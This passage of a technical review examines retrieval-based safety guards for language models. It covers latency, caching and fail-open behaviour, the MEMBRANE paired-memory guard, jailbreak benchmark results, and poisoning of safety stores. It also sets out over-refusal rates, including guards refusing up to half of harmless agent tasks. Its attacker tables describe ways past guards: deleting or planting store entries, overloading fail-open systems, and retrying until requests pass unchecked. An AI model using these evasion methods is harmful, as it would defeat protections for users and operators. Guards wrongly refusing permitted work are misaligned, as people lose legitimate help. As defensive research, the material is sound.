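At 100 requests per second, the server has spare time between requests, so it quickly clears any queue that forms. At 180, only a tenth of its time is spare, so a short burst can leave a queue that takes many milliseconds to clear while new requests keep joining it. An 80% rise in traffic therefore makes the average time per request five times as long. At 200 or more requests per second, the queue keeps growing.

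Real guards can be faster or slower than this model predicts. If every check took exactly 5 ms, the average time at 180 requests per second would be 27.5 ms instead of 50. Bursty traffic makes the wait longer. *CacheSmith* (2026), a study of RAG serving, tests both random and bursty arrivals. It allows up to four times the basic time limit for bursty traffic but only twice the limit for random traffic.

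ADRAG's measured times are lower than expected if requests arrived at random and the guard checked them one at a time. At 300 requests per second and about 2.8 ms per check, the guard would be busy 84% of the time and requests would wait an average of about 7 ms before being checked, yet 99% of the measured times are below 3.1 ms. The guard may have processed several requests together, the test may have sent them at regular intervals, or the clock may have started only when a request left the queue. With irregular traffic, response times will probably vary more than the published figures show.

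*Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) load-tested a complete retrieval system that ran a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor, with several model calls per request. A single user waited 4.9 seconds on average. With 100 users, the median wait was about 25 seconds at 4.4 requests per second, and beyond about 130 users throughput fell. These figures may be somewhat unreliable. By Little's law, 4.4 requests per second at 25 seconds each implies 110 requests in progress, but there were only 100 users, and they paused for 5 to 10 seconds between requests. The one-minute measurements may have been too short for responses this slow. The system needs far more computation than ADRAG, but a safeguard that makes several calls to a language model would face the same kind of delay.

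### Batching and parallel checks

Graphics processors can check several short requests in little more time than one, because they load the model's weights once for the whole group. But early requests have to wait for later ones. At 300 requests per second, a new one arrives every 3.3 ms on average, so the first request in a fixed batch of eight would wait about 23 ms. ADRAG's server uses dynamic batching, which groups requests that arrive close together without requiring a fixed number.

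Engineering of this kind can matter as much as the choice of index. *OpRAG* (2026) cut retrieval from 69.9 to 28.2 ms with more efficient search steps while returning the same five passages. It cut the combined time for retrieval and generation from 217 to 103 ms, partly by batching and by searching on the CPU while the GPU generated answers. In *InferScale* (2026), moving the index from the GPU to the CPU added 100 to 150 ms before the first word of an answer, which is more than 15 times ADRAG's whole time limit.

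For each request, embedding, search and classification have to happen in that order. But separate safeguards can run at the same time, and tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, points out that the user then waits only for the slowest one. The protected model can also start writing while the guard works, as long as the system holds back the text until the guard reaches a verdict. If the guard takes 5 ms and the first word takes 60 ms, the check adds no delay. However, the operator pays for some answers that nobody sees, and a model that operates software tools must not act before the verdict. SCR can't run alongside the model in this way because its examples have to be in the prompt before the model starts.

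Speeding up one step may only move the queue to another. *Less can be More* (2026) measured waiting times for a language model and for the model that reranks its documents. Under heavy load, the reranker could become the bottleneck even when the language model was much larger. A safeguard that has a model vet each retrieved entry before the guard reads it could have the same problem, so load tests should measure the queue at every step.

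### Cascades

A cascade sends every request through a cheap filter and only the doubtful ones to a slower guard:

average time = cheap time + share passed on × slow time

If a 5 ms filter passes 10% of requests to a guard that takes 2.33 seconds, the average check takes 238 ms. At 300 requests per second, about 71 checks would be in progress at once, compared with 699 without the filter.

Some users will wait longer than the average suggests, because the requests sent to the slower guard will mostly be those that resemble attacks. A chemistry student, for example, might wait more than two seconds for almost every answer. The filter also limits how many attacks the cascade can stop. If it clears 10% of attacks as harmless, the cascade's ASR can't fall below 10%, however good the slower guard is.

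Skipping the search is another possibility. *L-RAG* (2026) uses a 50 ms check to decide whether a question needs retrieval at all, which saves time only if

retrieval time > checking time / (1 − share that still needs retrieval)

The break-even point in its tests was 192 ms, which implies that about 74% of questions still needed retrieval. ADRAG's lookup takes less than 2 ms, so a check like this would only slow it down.

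### Why changing examples defeat the prompt cache

For each token in a prompt, a language model computes numbers that later tokens use. Servers store these numbers in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values") and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. Only the identical beginning can be reused, because each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it. *Fairway* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used serving program, divides the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and stops reusing cached numbers at the first block that differs.

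Suppose a guard's prompt contains fixed instructions, then retrieved examples A, B and C, then the request. If the next request retrieves A, C and B, in that order, the server can reuse its computation for the instructions and A but has to recompute the rest. If the next request retrieves B first, the server can reuse only the computation for the instructions. Fixed refusal examples, like those in ICD, don't have this problem because they are the same every time.

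The same set of examples can miss the cache if they appear in a different order. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) notes that n retrieved passages can appear in n! orders, which is 120 for a top-5 search. *CacheClip* (2025) notes that a slight change in the question can alter both the passages and their order, so usually only the first passage benefits from the cache. *ContextPilot* (2025) reports that servers reused only 4.6% and 5.5% of the cache in two document question-answering tests, even though related questions retrieved many of the same documents.

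An operator can recover some of the benefit by putting all fixed text at the start of the prompt and always sorting the examples the same way, such as by entry number. Sorting reduces the 120 possible orders of the same five entries to one, but the guard can no longer use the order to identify the closest entry.

The server could instead compute the numbers for each stored example separately and join them when needed. This takes a lot of storage, with CacheSmith's precomputed collections ranging from 39 to 707 GB. It can also reduce accuracy, because the server processes each example as if the others weren't there. *SAFE-KV* (2026) found no change in answers with up to four documents, but worse results with sixteen unless the system recomputed part of the text. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) found that accuracy fell further when the other passages resembled the one with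 the answer. This may be a problem for safeguards, because they retrieve the examples closest to a request, and those naturally resemble each other. The method would need testing on safe and unsafe examples with nearly the same wording.

ModernBERT can't reuse computation for the start of a prompt when the rest changes, because it processes text in both directions and a change at the end alters the values computed for the beginning. ADRAG keeps latency low by using a small model instead. Any guard can save its verdicts and reuse them for identical requests, provided the operator clears them whenever the retrieval store changes.

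### When the search takes too long

Every time limit needs a rule for the requests that exceed it. A safeguard fails open if it lets unchecked requests through, and it fails closed if it blocks them. If t is the share of requests that time out,

- failing open: ASR = (1 − t) × normal ASR + t × ASR without the safeguard
- failing closed: FRR = (1 − t) × normal FRR + t

Suppose the ASR is 5% with the safeguard and 60% without it, the FRR is 3%, and 1% of requests time out. Failing open raises the ASR to 5.55%, and failing closed raises the FRR to 3.97%. Failing open causes the smaller increase, but these figures don't account for retries. If timeouts are independent, an attacker who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one copy through unchecked.

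Timeouts are also more common when traffic is heavy. In the queue above, with a 100 ms limit, about 1 in 22,000 requests times out at 100 requests per second, and about 1 in 7 at 180. A safeguard that fails open is therefore weakest under heavy traffic, which an attacker may be able to cause deliberately.

Commercial products handle a failed or slow check in different ways. Microsoft's *content filter* documentation for Azure describes a system that fails open, meaning that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response includes an error message. LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different models, has opposite defaults for two of the guards it supports. According to its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* page, LiteLLM logs a timeout and lets the request through, but according to its *Vigil Guard* page, the default is to return an error.

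The default can depend on the type of failure. Fiddler, which sells monitoring and guard software, blocks requests by default if its service is unreachable but allows them if a check inside the service times out. Cisco's *Fail modes* page explains three settings in one product that all use the terms "fail open" and "fail closed", so an operator who changes only one may wrongly believe that the system blocks unchecked requests. TrueFoundry, another routing service, recommends first only recording violations, then blocking them but letting requests through on errors, and finally blocking on errors too if the operator needs strict compliance.

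If the search fails, a retrieval-based safeguard can also fall back on its guard alone. ADRAG's guard already classifies requests on its own when no stored entry is similar enough, which happened for about a fifth of ToxicChat requests. Class-RAG's guard ranked unfamiliar image prompts better without examples than with irrelevant ones. For a short outage, this fallback is probably better than allowing or blocking everything. But the guard would have no access to attacks the operator had added to the store since the guard was last trained, which are the ones it is most likely to miss.

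## MEMBRANE: limiting wrongful refusals as attack memory grows

Operators usually add to a safety store after an attack gets through, so the store fills up with attacks. Suppose it holds one in which someone posed as a researcher to ask how traffickers sell elephant ivory. When a conservation student asks about the ivory trade, every entry the search returns may describe an attack, and the guard may refuse. Each new entry can cause wrongful refusals on another topic.

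Choi and colleagues at KAIST and KakaoBank designed MEMBRANE in 2026 to prevent these refusals. Each entry in its store combines conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing a similar one, so MEMBRANE always retrieves both together. They call a store with only blocking conditions "one-sided". Class-RAG also gives its guard safe examples, but it searches for them separately, so they may have little to do with the unsafe ones.

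### Inside one entry

The ivory attack is one of the paper's examples. The original request, from HarmBench, asks for the best places in South Africa to sell ivory without getting caught. PAP, an attack that rewrites requests using techniques of persuasion, turned it into a researcher's appeal for information to help stop poaching. The guard let it through, and MEMBRANE then wrote this entry (shortened and reworded here):

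| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Persuasion: non-violent crimes |
| Strategy | Persuasion, with academic research as the excuse |
| Harm sought | Practical knowledge that supports illegal activity |
| Action requested | Details of places and channels for selling ivory |
| Block if | The request uses persuasive framing to ask for operational detail about illegal activities |
| Evidence needed | The framing, together with a question about illegal distribution |
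| Allow | Requests for the best places in South Africa to watch and photograph elephants legally |

To fill in the last row, MEMBRANE needs a harmless counterpart to the attack. Here the counterpart was a request about watching elephants, and the entry repeats it almost word for word. This exception is too narrow to help the conservation student, whose question really is about illegal trade. Another entry, which came from an attempt to extract a passage of *A Game of Thrones*, has a more useful exception that allows any analysis of a work that doesn't reproduce the text.

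MEMBRANE labels entries by attack strategy instead of topic. It has eight named strategies, including persuasion, role-play, encoding the request and splitting it into innocent-looking parts, plus a category for everything else. The entry about ivory could therefore also help against someone who poses as a researcher to ask about credit-card fraud. This should keep the store small, since nine strategy labels and, say, twelve kinds of harm make only 108 combinations.

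The labels aren't always consistent. Two of the published attacks are requests to play an AI in a research simulation, but MEMBRANE labels one as persuasion and the other as role-play. This probably does little harm, because the search compares the request with the text of the whole entry.

### Writing and using entries

MEMBRANE learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless:

1. The guard judges both requests. The outcome counts as a jailbreak if it allows the harmful one and as an over-refusal if it blocks the harmless one.
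2. A language model called the planner checks which existing entries the search found. It then chooses to create an entry, update one, delete one that misled the guard, or do nothing.
3. For a new or updated entry, another model call writes the text.
4. Ordinary software rejects entries that are incomplete, that have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with an existing entry, or that would take the store past 200 entries.

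The planner bases its choice mainly on whether the store already covers the strategy, so MEMBRANE may write an entry even when the guard blocked the attack. If an entry already covers it, the planner should update that entry, which slows the growth of the store. But each entry then affects more requests, so a bad update can do more damage than a bad example in a store of 50,000 examples. Once the store is full, MEMBRANE can't add an entry for a new strategy until it deletes an old one.

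To check an incoming request, MEMBRANE takes three steps:

1. A small embedding model with 300 million parameters finds the 15 closest entries.
2. A filter, which Choi and colleagues call the Retrieval Critic, judges whether each entry applies, may apply or doesn't apply. It removes those that don't, and normally at most five go to the guard.
3. The guard reads the request, a list of banned categories and the remaining entries, then decides whether to allow the request.

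If the filter finds nothing that clearly applies, the guard still gets a few of the closest entries, so even a request for a bread recipe reaches it with descriptions of attacks attached. In the main tests, the planner, writer, filter and guard all ran on Qwen3-8B, the same small open model that was being protected.

### Results on HarmBench and AgentHarm

HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, and a large language model wrote a harmless counterpart for each. Choi and colleagues used 80 of the requests to build the store, a step they call warm-up, and 320 for testing. AgentHarm has 208 harmful tasks for agents (models that operate software tools) and comes with its own harmless counterparts. They used 32 of these pairs for warm-up and 176 for testing.

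Six attacks disguised the harmful requests. The warm-up evidently included the same attacks applied to other requests, so this part of the study tests new requests in familiar disguises. The store stayed fixed during testing.

| Attack | HarmBench: MEMBRANE | HarmBench: RAD | AgentHarm: MEMBRANE | AgentHarm: AGrail | AgentHarm: GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 22.3 / 6.1 | 45.9 / 3.4 | 53.2 / 14.0 | 55.7 / 29.0 | 35.8 / 52.3 |
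| PAIR | 16.0 / 4.1 | 36.9 / 3.8 | 44.3 / 7.4 | 50.0 / 31.3 | 10.8 / 52.3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (reuses strategies that worked before) | 20.5 / 2.9 | 60.6 / 4.4 | 42.8 / 8.0 | 47.2 / 30.7 | 24.4 / 52.8 |
| TAP | 8.2 / 4.9 | 30.0 / 3.1 | 26.3 / 8.9 | 39.8 / 27.8 | 8.5 / 52.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.3 / 4.1 | 11.3 / 3.1 | 11.9 / 9.7 | 34.1 / 31.8 | 31.3 / 52.8 |
| FlipAttack | 0.0 / 3.8 | 31.3 / 2.8 | 0.9 / 12.3 | 26.7 / 32.4 | 19.3 / 53.4 |

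(ASR / FRR, in percent. RAD, AGrail and GuardAgent are other guards with a memory.)

On AgentHarm, MEMBRANE refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, while AGrail and GuardAgent refused 28% to 53%. But it let through 53.2% of the harmful tasks disguised by PAP, and over 40% of those disguised by PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. Its attack success rates on these three are statistically indistinguishable from AGrail's, because each attack was tested on only 176 tasks. GuardAgent stopped more of these attacks but refused over half of the harmless tasks.

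The ASR of 53.2% is the share of harmful tasks that the system didn't refuse, whether or not the agent fully carried them out. AgentHarm also has a harm score that gives partial credit. Under PAP, this score averaged 31.4 out of 100 without a guard and 19.5 with MEMBRANE.

Choi and colleagues class RAD as one-sided, yet it refused fewer harmless HarmBench requests than MEMBRANE in five of the six comparisons, which complicates the case against one-sided stores. However, these requests were easy to recognize as harmless. Three of the researchers rated how harmful 100 of them looked, and the average was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5.

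The harmless requests also seem to have been undisguised. Llama Guard 3 refused exactly 3.4% of them in all six HarmBench attack comparisons, which suggests that each comparison used the same plain requests. A store organised by strategy is most likely to cause wrongful refusals when a harmless request uses the same strategy as an attack, such as when a real researcher explains the purpose of a question. The main tests therefore provide little evidence about how often such users would be refused.

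Two outside benchmarks provide a better check, because other researchers wrote their harmless prompts to sound dangerous. With the store added, the same guard refused 9.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts instead of 16.0%. On OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set, its FRR fell from 56.9% to 33.5%. The guard still blocked about 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, so it hadn't simply become more permissive. But it also refused a third of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, which is still a lot. Llama Guard 3 refused 18.7% of them, though it blocked only 82% of XSTest's harmful prompts.

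The low FRR on AgentHarm also depends on the model. Choi and colleagues repeated the test with four other open models, which apparently ran both the guard and the agent. In 23 of the 24 results, the FRR was between about 20% and 48%. Qwen3-32B, the largest, let through at most 19% of harmful tasks under any attack, but it refused 35% to 48% of harmless ones. An operator therefore can't expect an FRR of 7% to 14% after switching models, even to a more capable one.

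### How much the pairing helps

GuardAgent and AGrail differ from MEMBRANE in many ways, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of paired entries. Choi and colleagues also built up their own system one part at a time, with the same guard throughout:

| What the guard has | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench FRR | AgentHarm ASR | AgentHarm FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
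| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Structured entries, one-sided | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Added fields for blocking and allowing | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| Entries written from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| Full system, with the filter | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

(Averages over the six attacks and the undisguised requests.)

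One-sided structured entries cut the HarmBench ASR by more than two-thirds but tripled the FRR there and nearly doubled it on AgentHarm. Adding fields for allowed requests did little by itself, presumably because the writer had no harmless request to base them on. When each entry was written from a pair, the FRR fell slightly below its level without a store. All of the ASR improvement remained on HarmBench, and most of it remained on AgentHarm.

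This is the strongest evidence for paired entries, since the guard stayed the same and only its store changed. It also suggests why one-sided entries cause refusals. General rules about attack strategies raised the FRR, while records of past requests didn't. A rule about research framing is broad enough to cover attacks that no stored example resembles, so it also covers more harmless requests.

Removing parts from the finished system gave similar results. Without pairs, the FRR rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. Removing only the blocking and allowing conditions raised the AgentHarm FRR to 20.5% but lowered the ASR from 25.9% to 19.4%. On agent tasks, these conditions therefore prevent many wrongful refusals but also let some attacks through.

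The full system's average FRR on AgentHarm is 6.3% in the removal test, 9.4% in the detailed main results and 14.0% in the table above, which comes from a later version of the software. The effect of pairing is larger than these differences, but a gap of a few points between two versions may not be meaningful.

### How many examples it needs

Most of the benefit came from the first few warm-up pairs. On HarmBench, seven pairs raised F1 by about 20 points, and all 80 raised it by 32.6. On AgentHarm, eight pairs added 7.3 points, and all 32 added 10.7. Later examples mostly refine existing entries instead of adding new ones, which may partly explain why they helped less.

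Choi and colleagues report only F1 for this experiment. F1 can rise even when the FRR rises, if the ASR falls enough, so we can't tell from F1 alone whether adding examples causes more wrongful refusals.

MEMBRANE also tests stores built from one attack against the other attacks. On HarmBench, F1 averaged 80.8, which is 87% of the 92.8 scored when the stored attack matched the test. On AgentHarm, it averaged 69.5, which is 88% of the 79.0 scored with matching attacks.

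These percentages overstate the transfer, because a guard with no store already scored 60.5 on HarmBench and 71.5 on AgentHarm in the build-up test. Measured from those scores, entries about other attacks provided roughly 60% of the improvement on HarmBench and none on AgentHarm. The comparison is rough, since the build-up test also included undisguised requests, which are probably easier. Still, only HarmBench provides good evidence of transfer.

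### Learning from live traffic

In another test, the store kept changing while the guard was in use. Choi and colleagues left one attack out of the warm-up and built a small store from the other five, using 28 pairs for HarmBench and 8 for AgentHarm. They then sent the guard a stream of requests disguised with the omitted attack, mixed with harmless counterparts. The guard judged each request before the system could learn from it.

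A model from a different family reviewed the decisions and supplied the feedback without seeing the correct labels. Using the correct labels instead changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points per attack on HarmBench, so mistakes by the reviewer had little effect there.

| New attack | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench FRR | AgentHarm ASR | AgentHarm FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 46.6 → 27.0 | 2.5 → 5.4 | 73.9 → 34.5 | 5.1 → 17.0 |
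| PAIR | 17.2 → 16.4 | 5.0 → 5.1 | 42.0 → 23.2 | 4.0 → 10.7 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8 → 20.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 53.4 → 39.9 | 4.5 → 9.4 |
| TAP | 15.9 → 8.0 | 2.8 → 4.5 | 27.8 → 14.3 | 9.1 → 15.1 |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 31.2 → 1.8 | 7.4 → 13.0 |
| FlipAttack | 15.0 → 0.7 | 5.0 → 4.8 | 33.0 → 6.5 | 8.0 → 17.6 |

(Percentages with the store fixed → at the end of the stream with learning on.)

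F1 improved clearly on 11 of the 12 streams, all except PAIR on HarmBench, but false refusals also rose on 11 of the 12. On AgentHarm, the average ASR fell from 43.6% to 20.0%, while the average FRR rose from 6.4% to 13.8%. On HarmBench, the average FRR rose by only about one point. For comparison, Choi and colleagues retrained a guard, which had a much higher FRR on the HarmBench streams.

These comparisons are the study's most direct evidence about growth. Each starts from the same store and changes only whether it can learn, so learning must have caused the extra wrongful refusals. Because this happened even though every new entry came from a pair, pairing limits the increase but doesn't prevent it.

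Choi and colleagues argue that the small starting store made the guard too permissive, and that learning moved it towards the balance it reaches after a full warm-up. The figures mostly fit this explanation, since the final FRR on AgentHarm was 9% to 18%, only a little above the 7% to 14% in the main test. A longer stream would show whether the rate levels off there or keeps rising.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Half of the requests in these streams were harmful. If only one in a thousand were harmful, the average changes on AgentHarm would cause about 316 extra wrongful refusals for each extra attack blocked. The number should be lower on ordinary traffic, but it could still be too high for many services.

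Every attack in the test also came with a ready-made harmless counterpart. In real use, a person or a model would have to write each one, which Choi and colleagues leave for future work. Bad counterparts could produce exceptions as narrow as the one about watching elephants, and the FRR might then rise faster.

### How small the stores were

These stores are limited to 200 entries, far fewer than SCR's 50,000 or Class-RAG's 8,741. In the main tests, the 80 warm-up pairs on HarmBench could produce at most 80 entries, and the 32 pairs on AgentHarm at most 32. A search that returns 15 of 32 entries retrieves almost half the store, so these tests hardly show whether the search can find the right entry among many.

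The false-match formula for threshold filters doesn't apply directly, since a match never triggers a refusal by itself. The extra refusals must come from how the guard interprets the entries. A store with thousands of entries might have both this problem and the usual difficulties of searching a large collection.

Storing strategies may make such a large store unnecessary. If most new attacks combine known strategies, as Choi and colleagues assume, a few hundred well-written entries could cover many of them. But no published test runs long enough to show what happens once the store is full and most changes are updates to old entries, which an operator would still need to know.

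### The cost of two model calls

The full system makes two language-model calls per request, one for the filter and one for the guard. It averaged 12.89 seconds per request on HarmBench and 14.59 on AgentHarm when checking one request at a time on an RTX A6000 graphics processor. Without the filter, it averaged 2.33 and 2.43 seconds. At the 300 requests per second in ADRAG's test, the full system would have about 3,900 checks in progress at once.

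The filter is slow mainly because it writes out a verdict on each candidate. The full system generates 505 tokens per request on HarmBench, compared with 83 without the filter. The filter raises F1 from 91.7 to 93.4 on HarmBench and from 78.6 to 82.2 on AgentHarm. Most chat services would probably do better without it, although it might become more useful in a larger store with more irrelevant matches.

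MEMBRANE's speed should depend very little on the number of entries in its memory, because the filter never reads more than 15 of them. Adding entries is therefore more likely to affect its accuracy than its speed.

### Storing attack texts as well as strategies

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate stores of attack texts and attack strategies. The system first compares a request with about 2,400 jailbreak prompts. If none is close enough, a language model compares the request with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks. A third store, with about 900 harmful answers, helps the system check the protected model's reply.

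Strategy summaries alone worked well against most attacks, but the stored texts were more useful against PAIR and TAP, which rewrite each request repeatedly. PAIR is also one of the attacks MEMBRANE misses most often on AgentHarm, so storing some full attack texts might help.

GuardrailAgent caught 93.1% of attacks on the ChatGLM3-6B model before the model answered, and wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One of the wrongly flagged prompts was a software engineer's request for a debugging exercise for interns. It was flagged because it matched a stored "jailbreak", a prompt for the model to act as a coding tutor, which also looks harmless. The system collects prompts automatically from popular public datasets, so it can add prompts that aren't attacks to its store as it grows.

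Both published errors are role-plays, which made up only 100 of the harmless prompts. If all 16 errors were role-plays, the FRR on those 100 prompts would be 16%.

GuardrailAgent also adds a prompt to its store of attack texts when the reply check catches an attack that the input check missed. When the stores started empty, these additions raised detection from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. Chang and colleagues don't report how the FRR changed as the store grew. Because the feedback adds only attacks, it could cause the wrongful refusals that MEMBRANE's pairs are meant to limit. The input check takes 6.8 seconds on average and the reply check another 3.6, mostly because of calls to an outside model.

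### Holding new cases apart

In MEMBRANE, an accepted entry takes effect on the next request. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a more cautious system called MAAG. It keeps separate collections of hidden states for attacks and harmless requests. Hidden states are the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. For each new request, MAAG averages the closest stored states in each collection and chooses the label of the nearer average. One model then drafts a reply, and another uses the draft to check the label.

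New cases go into a short-term memory that the search doesn't cover. Only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples move to the long-term memory, where they can affect later decisions. An operator could use this delay to test each new entry on harmless requests. The delay would also give some protection against planted entries, a risk that Choi and colleagues tested separately. But a new attack keeps working until its entry moves to the long-term memory.

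Leng and colleagues don't test the holding stage separately or explain exactly how the system recognises a high-quality example. With Llama-3-8B, MAAG detected every attack encoded in Base64 but only 32% of those translated into Zulu. The published accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with a test set that contains only attacks, so they provide no evidence about wrongful refusals. Leng and colleagues describe false alarms on three other datasets as rare, but give no rate in the text. The processing time is also uncertain, since a table gives 2.94 (apparently seconds per request) and the text gives about 10 seconds.

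## Attacks on the safety store and on the search

An attacker may be able to make a safeguard fail without a clever jailbreak. They might change the entries that the safeguard looks up, so that it allows their requests or refuses other people's. They might also overload the safeguard, or learn enough about the store to avoid matching anything in it.

### What attackers can do and what they want

Attackers differ in how much of the system they can reach. Someone who works for the operator or has broken into the database may be able to write entries directly. Many more people can influence automatic updates, for example by reporting requests to a system like ADRAG or by publishing prompts in a dataset that the operator imports. Anyone with an account can send requests.

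| Aim | With write access | By influencing updates | By sending requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let harm through | Add a false "safe" example, or delete the entry that covers an attack | Get attacks recorded as harmless | Word a request so that the search misses the stored attacks |
| Cause refusals | Add false "unsafe" entries about an ordinary topic | Get harmless requests recorded as attacks | Overload a system that refuses whatever it can't check |
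| Learn what is stored | Usually possible already | Submit an entry and see what changes | Compare the responses to many similar requests |
| Exhaust capacity | Fill the store with junk | Trigger many updates | Send requests that are slow to check |

The poisoning experiments below all add entries. An attacker with write access might find it simpler to delete the one entry that covers an attack. The deletion would also be hard to notice, because a top-k search would still return k results.

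A system that learns from its own traffic may let outsiders add entries without access to the database. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites MINJA, an attack that plants entries in an agent's memory through queries alone, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate covers only getting entries into memory, and a planted entry may not change later decisions. An agent's general memory is probably also easier to write to than MEMBRANE's, where a planner and a validator check each entry. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that unfold over several sessions. Poisoning a safety store often works this way, because the planted entry has no effect until somebody sends a matching request, perhaps weeks later.

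### Poisoning MEMBRANE's memory

Choi and colleagues tested two attackers on HarmBench. The first can't see inside MEMBRANE but controls the feedback the system learns from, so every false entry has to pass through the normal learning process. The second knows the exact format of the entries and writes false ones straight into the store.

Choi and colleagues built a clean store from 80 pairs of requests, then added poisoned entries at rates of 10% and 20%. In one test, the entries presented harmless requests as unsafe to cause refusals, and in another they presented harmful requests as safe to let attacks through.

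| Attacker | Poison rate | Aiming for refusals: FRR | Aiming to let harm through: ASR | Aiming to let harm through: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Controls feedback | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Controls feedback | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Writes directly | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Writes directly | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Writes directly, unchecked entries given little weight | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
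| Writes directly, unchecked entries given little weight | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

(Each test has its own clean baseline, which is why the FRR without an attacker differs.)

When attackers could write directly to the store and 20% of its entries were poisoned, the FRR tripled to 32.1%. The ASR barely changed in any version of the other test. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 240 requests of each kind. If that was the test size, the guard let through three to six attacks each time.

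Choi and colleagues say the attack success rate stayed stable because retrieved entries enter the guard's prompt as background and can't override its verdict. But the entries that caused refusals entered the prompt in the same way, so the guard model's own safety training is a more likely reason. Reversing the labels in Class-RAG's library had a similar effect, causing far more wrongful blocks than missed attacks.

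The harmful requests in this test also seem to have been easy to recognise. With a clean store, the guard let through only 2.1% of them, compared with 11.2% in the earlier build-up test. In that earlier test, about 42 of every 100 attacks were blocked only because of the store. A false exemption could most easily let attacks like these through again, and the poisoning test may have contained few of them. The result is therefore good evidence that poisoning can cause refusals, but weaker evidence that it can't cause jailbreaks.

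The directly written entries supposedly appeared in 3.5% to 9.2% of the sets of entries that the search returned, and the filter removed 35% to 44% of those that appeared. The 9.2% is more likely the share of all retrieved entries that were poisoned. If only 9.2% of requests had retrieved a poisoned entry, the FRR could have risen by at most 9.2 percentage points, but it rose by 21.3. Poisoned entries therefore probably reached many more than 9.2% of requests.

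The store could hold at most 80 entries after the warm-up, so a rate of 20% means about 20 planted entries or fewer. The same rate in SCR's store of 50,000 would mean 10,000 planted entries, but an attacker who cares about one topic could need far fewer, because they have to outrank only the entries near that topic.

Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who has both the guard's prompt and access to the store, and who designs false exemptions to exploit that prompt. This omission is important because exemptions are the main difference between MEMBRANE and one-sided stores. The attacker is also realistic, since the researchers have released MEMBRANE's code and an operator who uses the published prompt can't assume that it is secret. Choi and colleagues say that stopping this attacker would take access control and monitoring, which the guard itself can't provide.

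### Giving unchecked entries less weight

The last two rows of the table use provenance, the record of who or what wrote an entry and whether anyone checked it. MEMBRANE ranks entries by

ranking score = similarity to the request × w

where w is 1 for a checked entry and 0.1 for an unchecked one. With these weights, the search returned none of the planted entries, and the FRR in the refusal test fell from 32.1% to 10.8%, its level without poisoning.

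This works almost like leaving unchecked entries out of the search. On MEMBRANE's similarity scale, an unchecked entry that matches the request perfectly scores 0.1, while a checked entry at right angles to the request, and presumably irrelevant to it, scores 0.5. The unchecked entry can therefore appear only if the store has too few checked entries to fill the results.

Giving unchecked entries a low weight also delays legitimate ones. If MEMBRANE writes a good entry about a new attack, that entry has no effect until someone checks it, yet quick updates are the main reason to use a safety store. A higher weight wouldn't avoid this trade-off. At a weight of 0.9, an unchecked entry with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.855 and ranks above a checked entry at 0.80, whether the unchecked entry is legitimate or planted. MAAG's short-term memory also delays legitimate entries.

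The method also depends on the provenance record being correct. An attacker who can write entries might mark them as checked, unless the operator stores the record separately or signs it. A plausible exemption could also get past a hurried reviewer. If poisoning succeeds, the operator can at least read MEMBRANE's entries and delete the false ones individually.

### Relabelled entries in an intrusion detector

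*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model that relies more heavily on the labels it retrieves. The model classifies network connections as harmless or as one of nine types of attack. The system describes each connection in words, finds similar examples in a store of 2,000, and gives the model five of them with their labels.

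The researchers poisoned this store by changing the labels on descriptions of attacks to "Benign" and adding them with their original embeddings. A search on a new attack of the same type was then likely to retrieve one of these mislabelled examples. The table gives the average F1 score over the ten categories (higher is better).

| Poison rate | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 |
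| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Poisoning 30% of the store cut the score by 38%. At poison rates of 5% and above, the defence was no better than doing nothing. The abstract reports "recovery" falling from 100% at the lowest poison rate to 57% at the highest, but these figures compare the defended system with a clean store, and the undefended system kept 62% of its clean score at the highest rate. Adding one or two poisoned entries had no effect, presumably because the other retrieved examples outweighed them.

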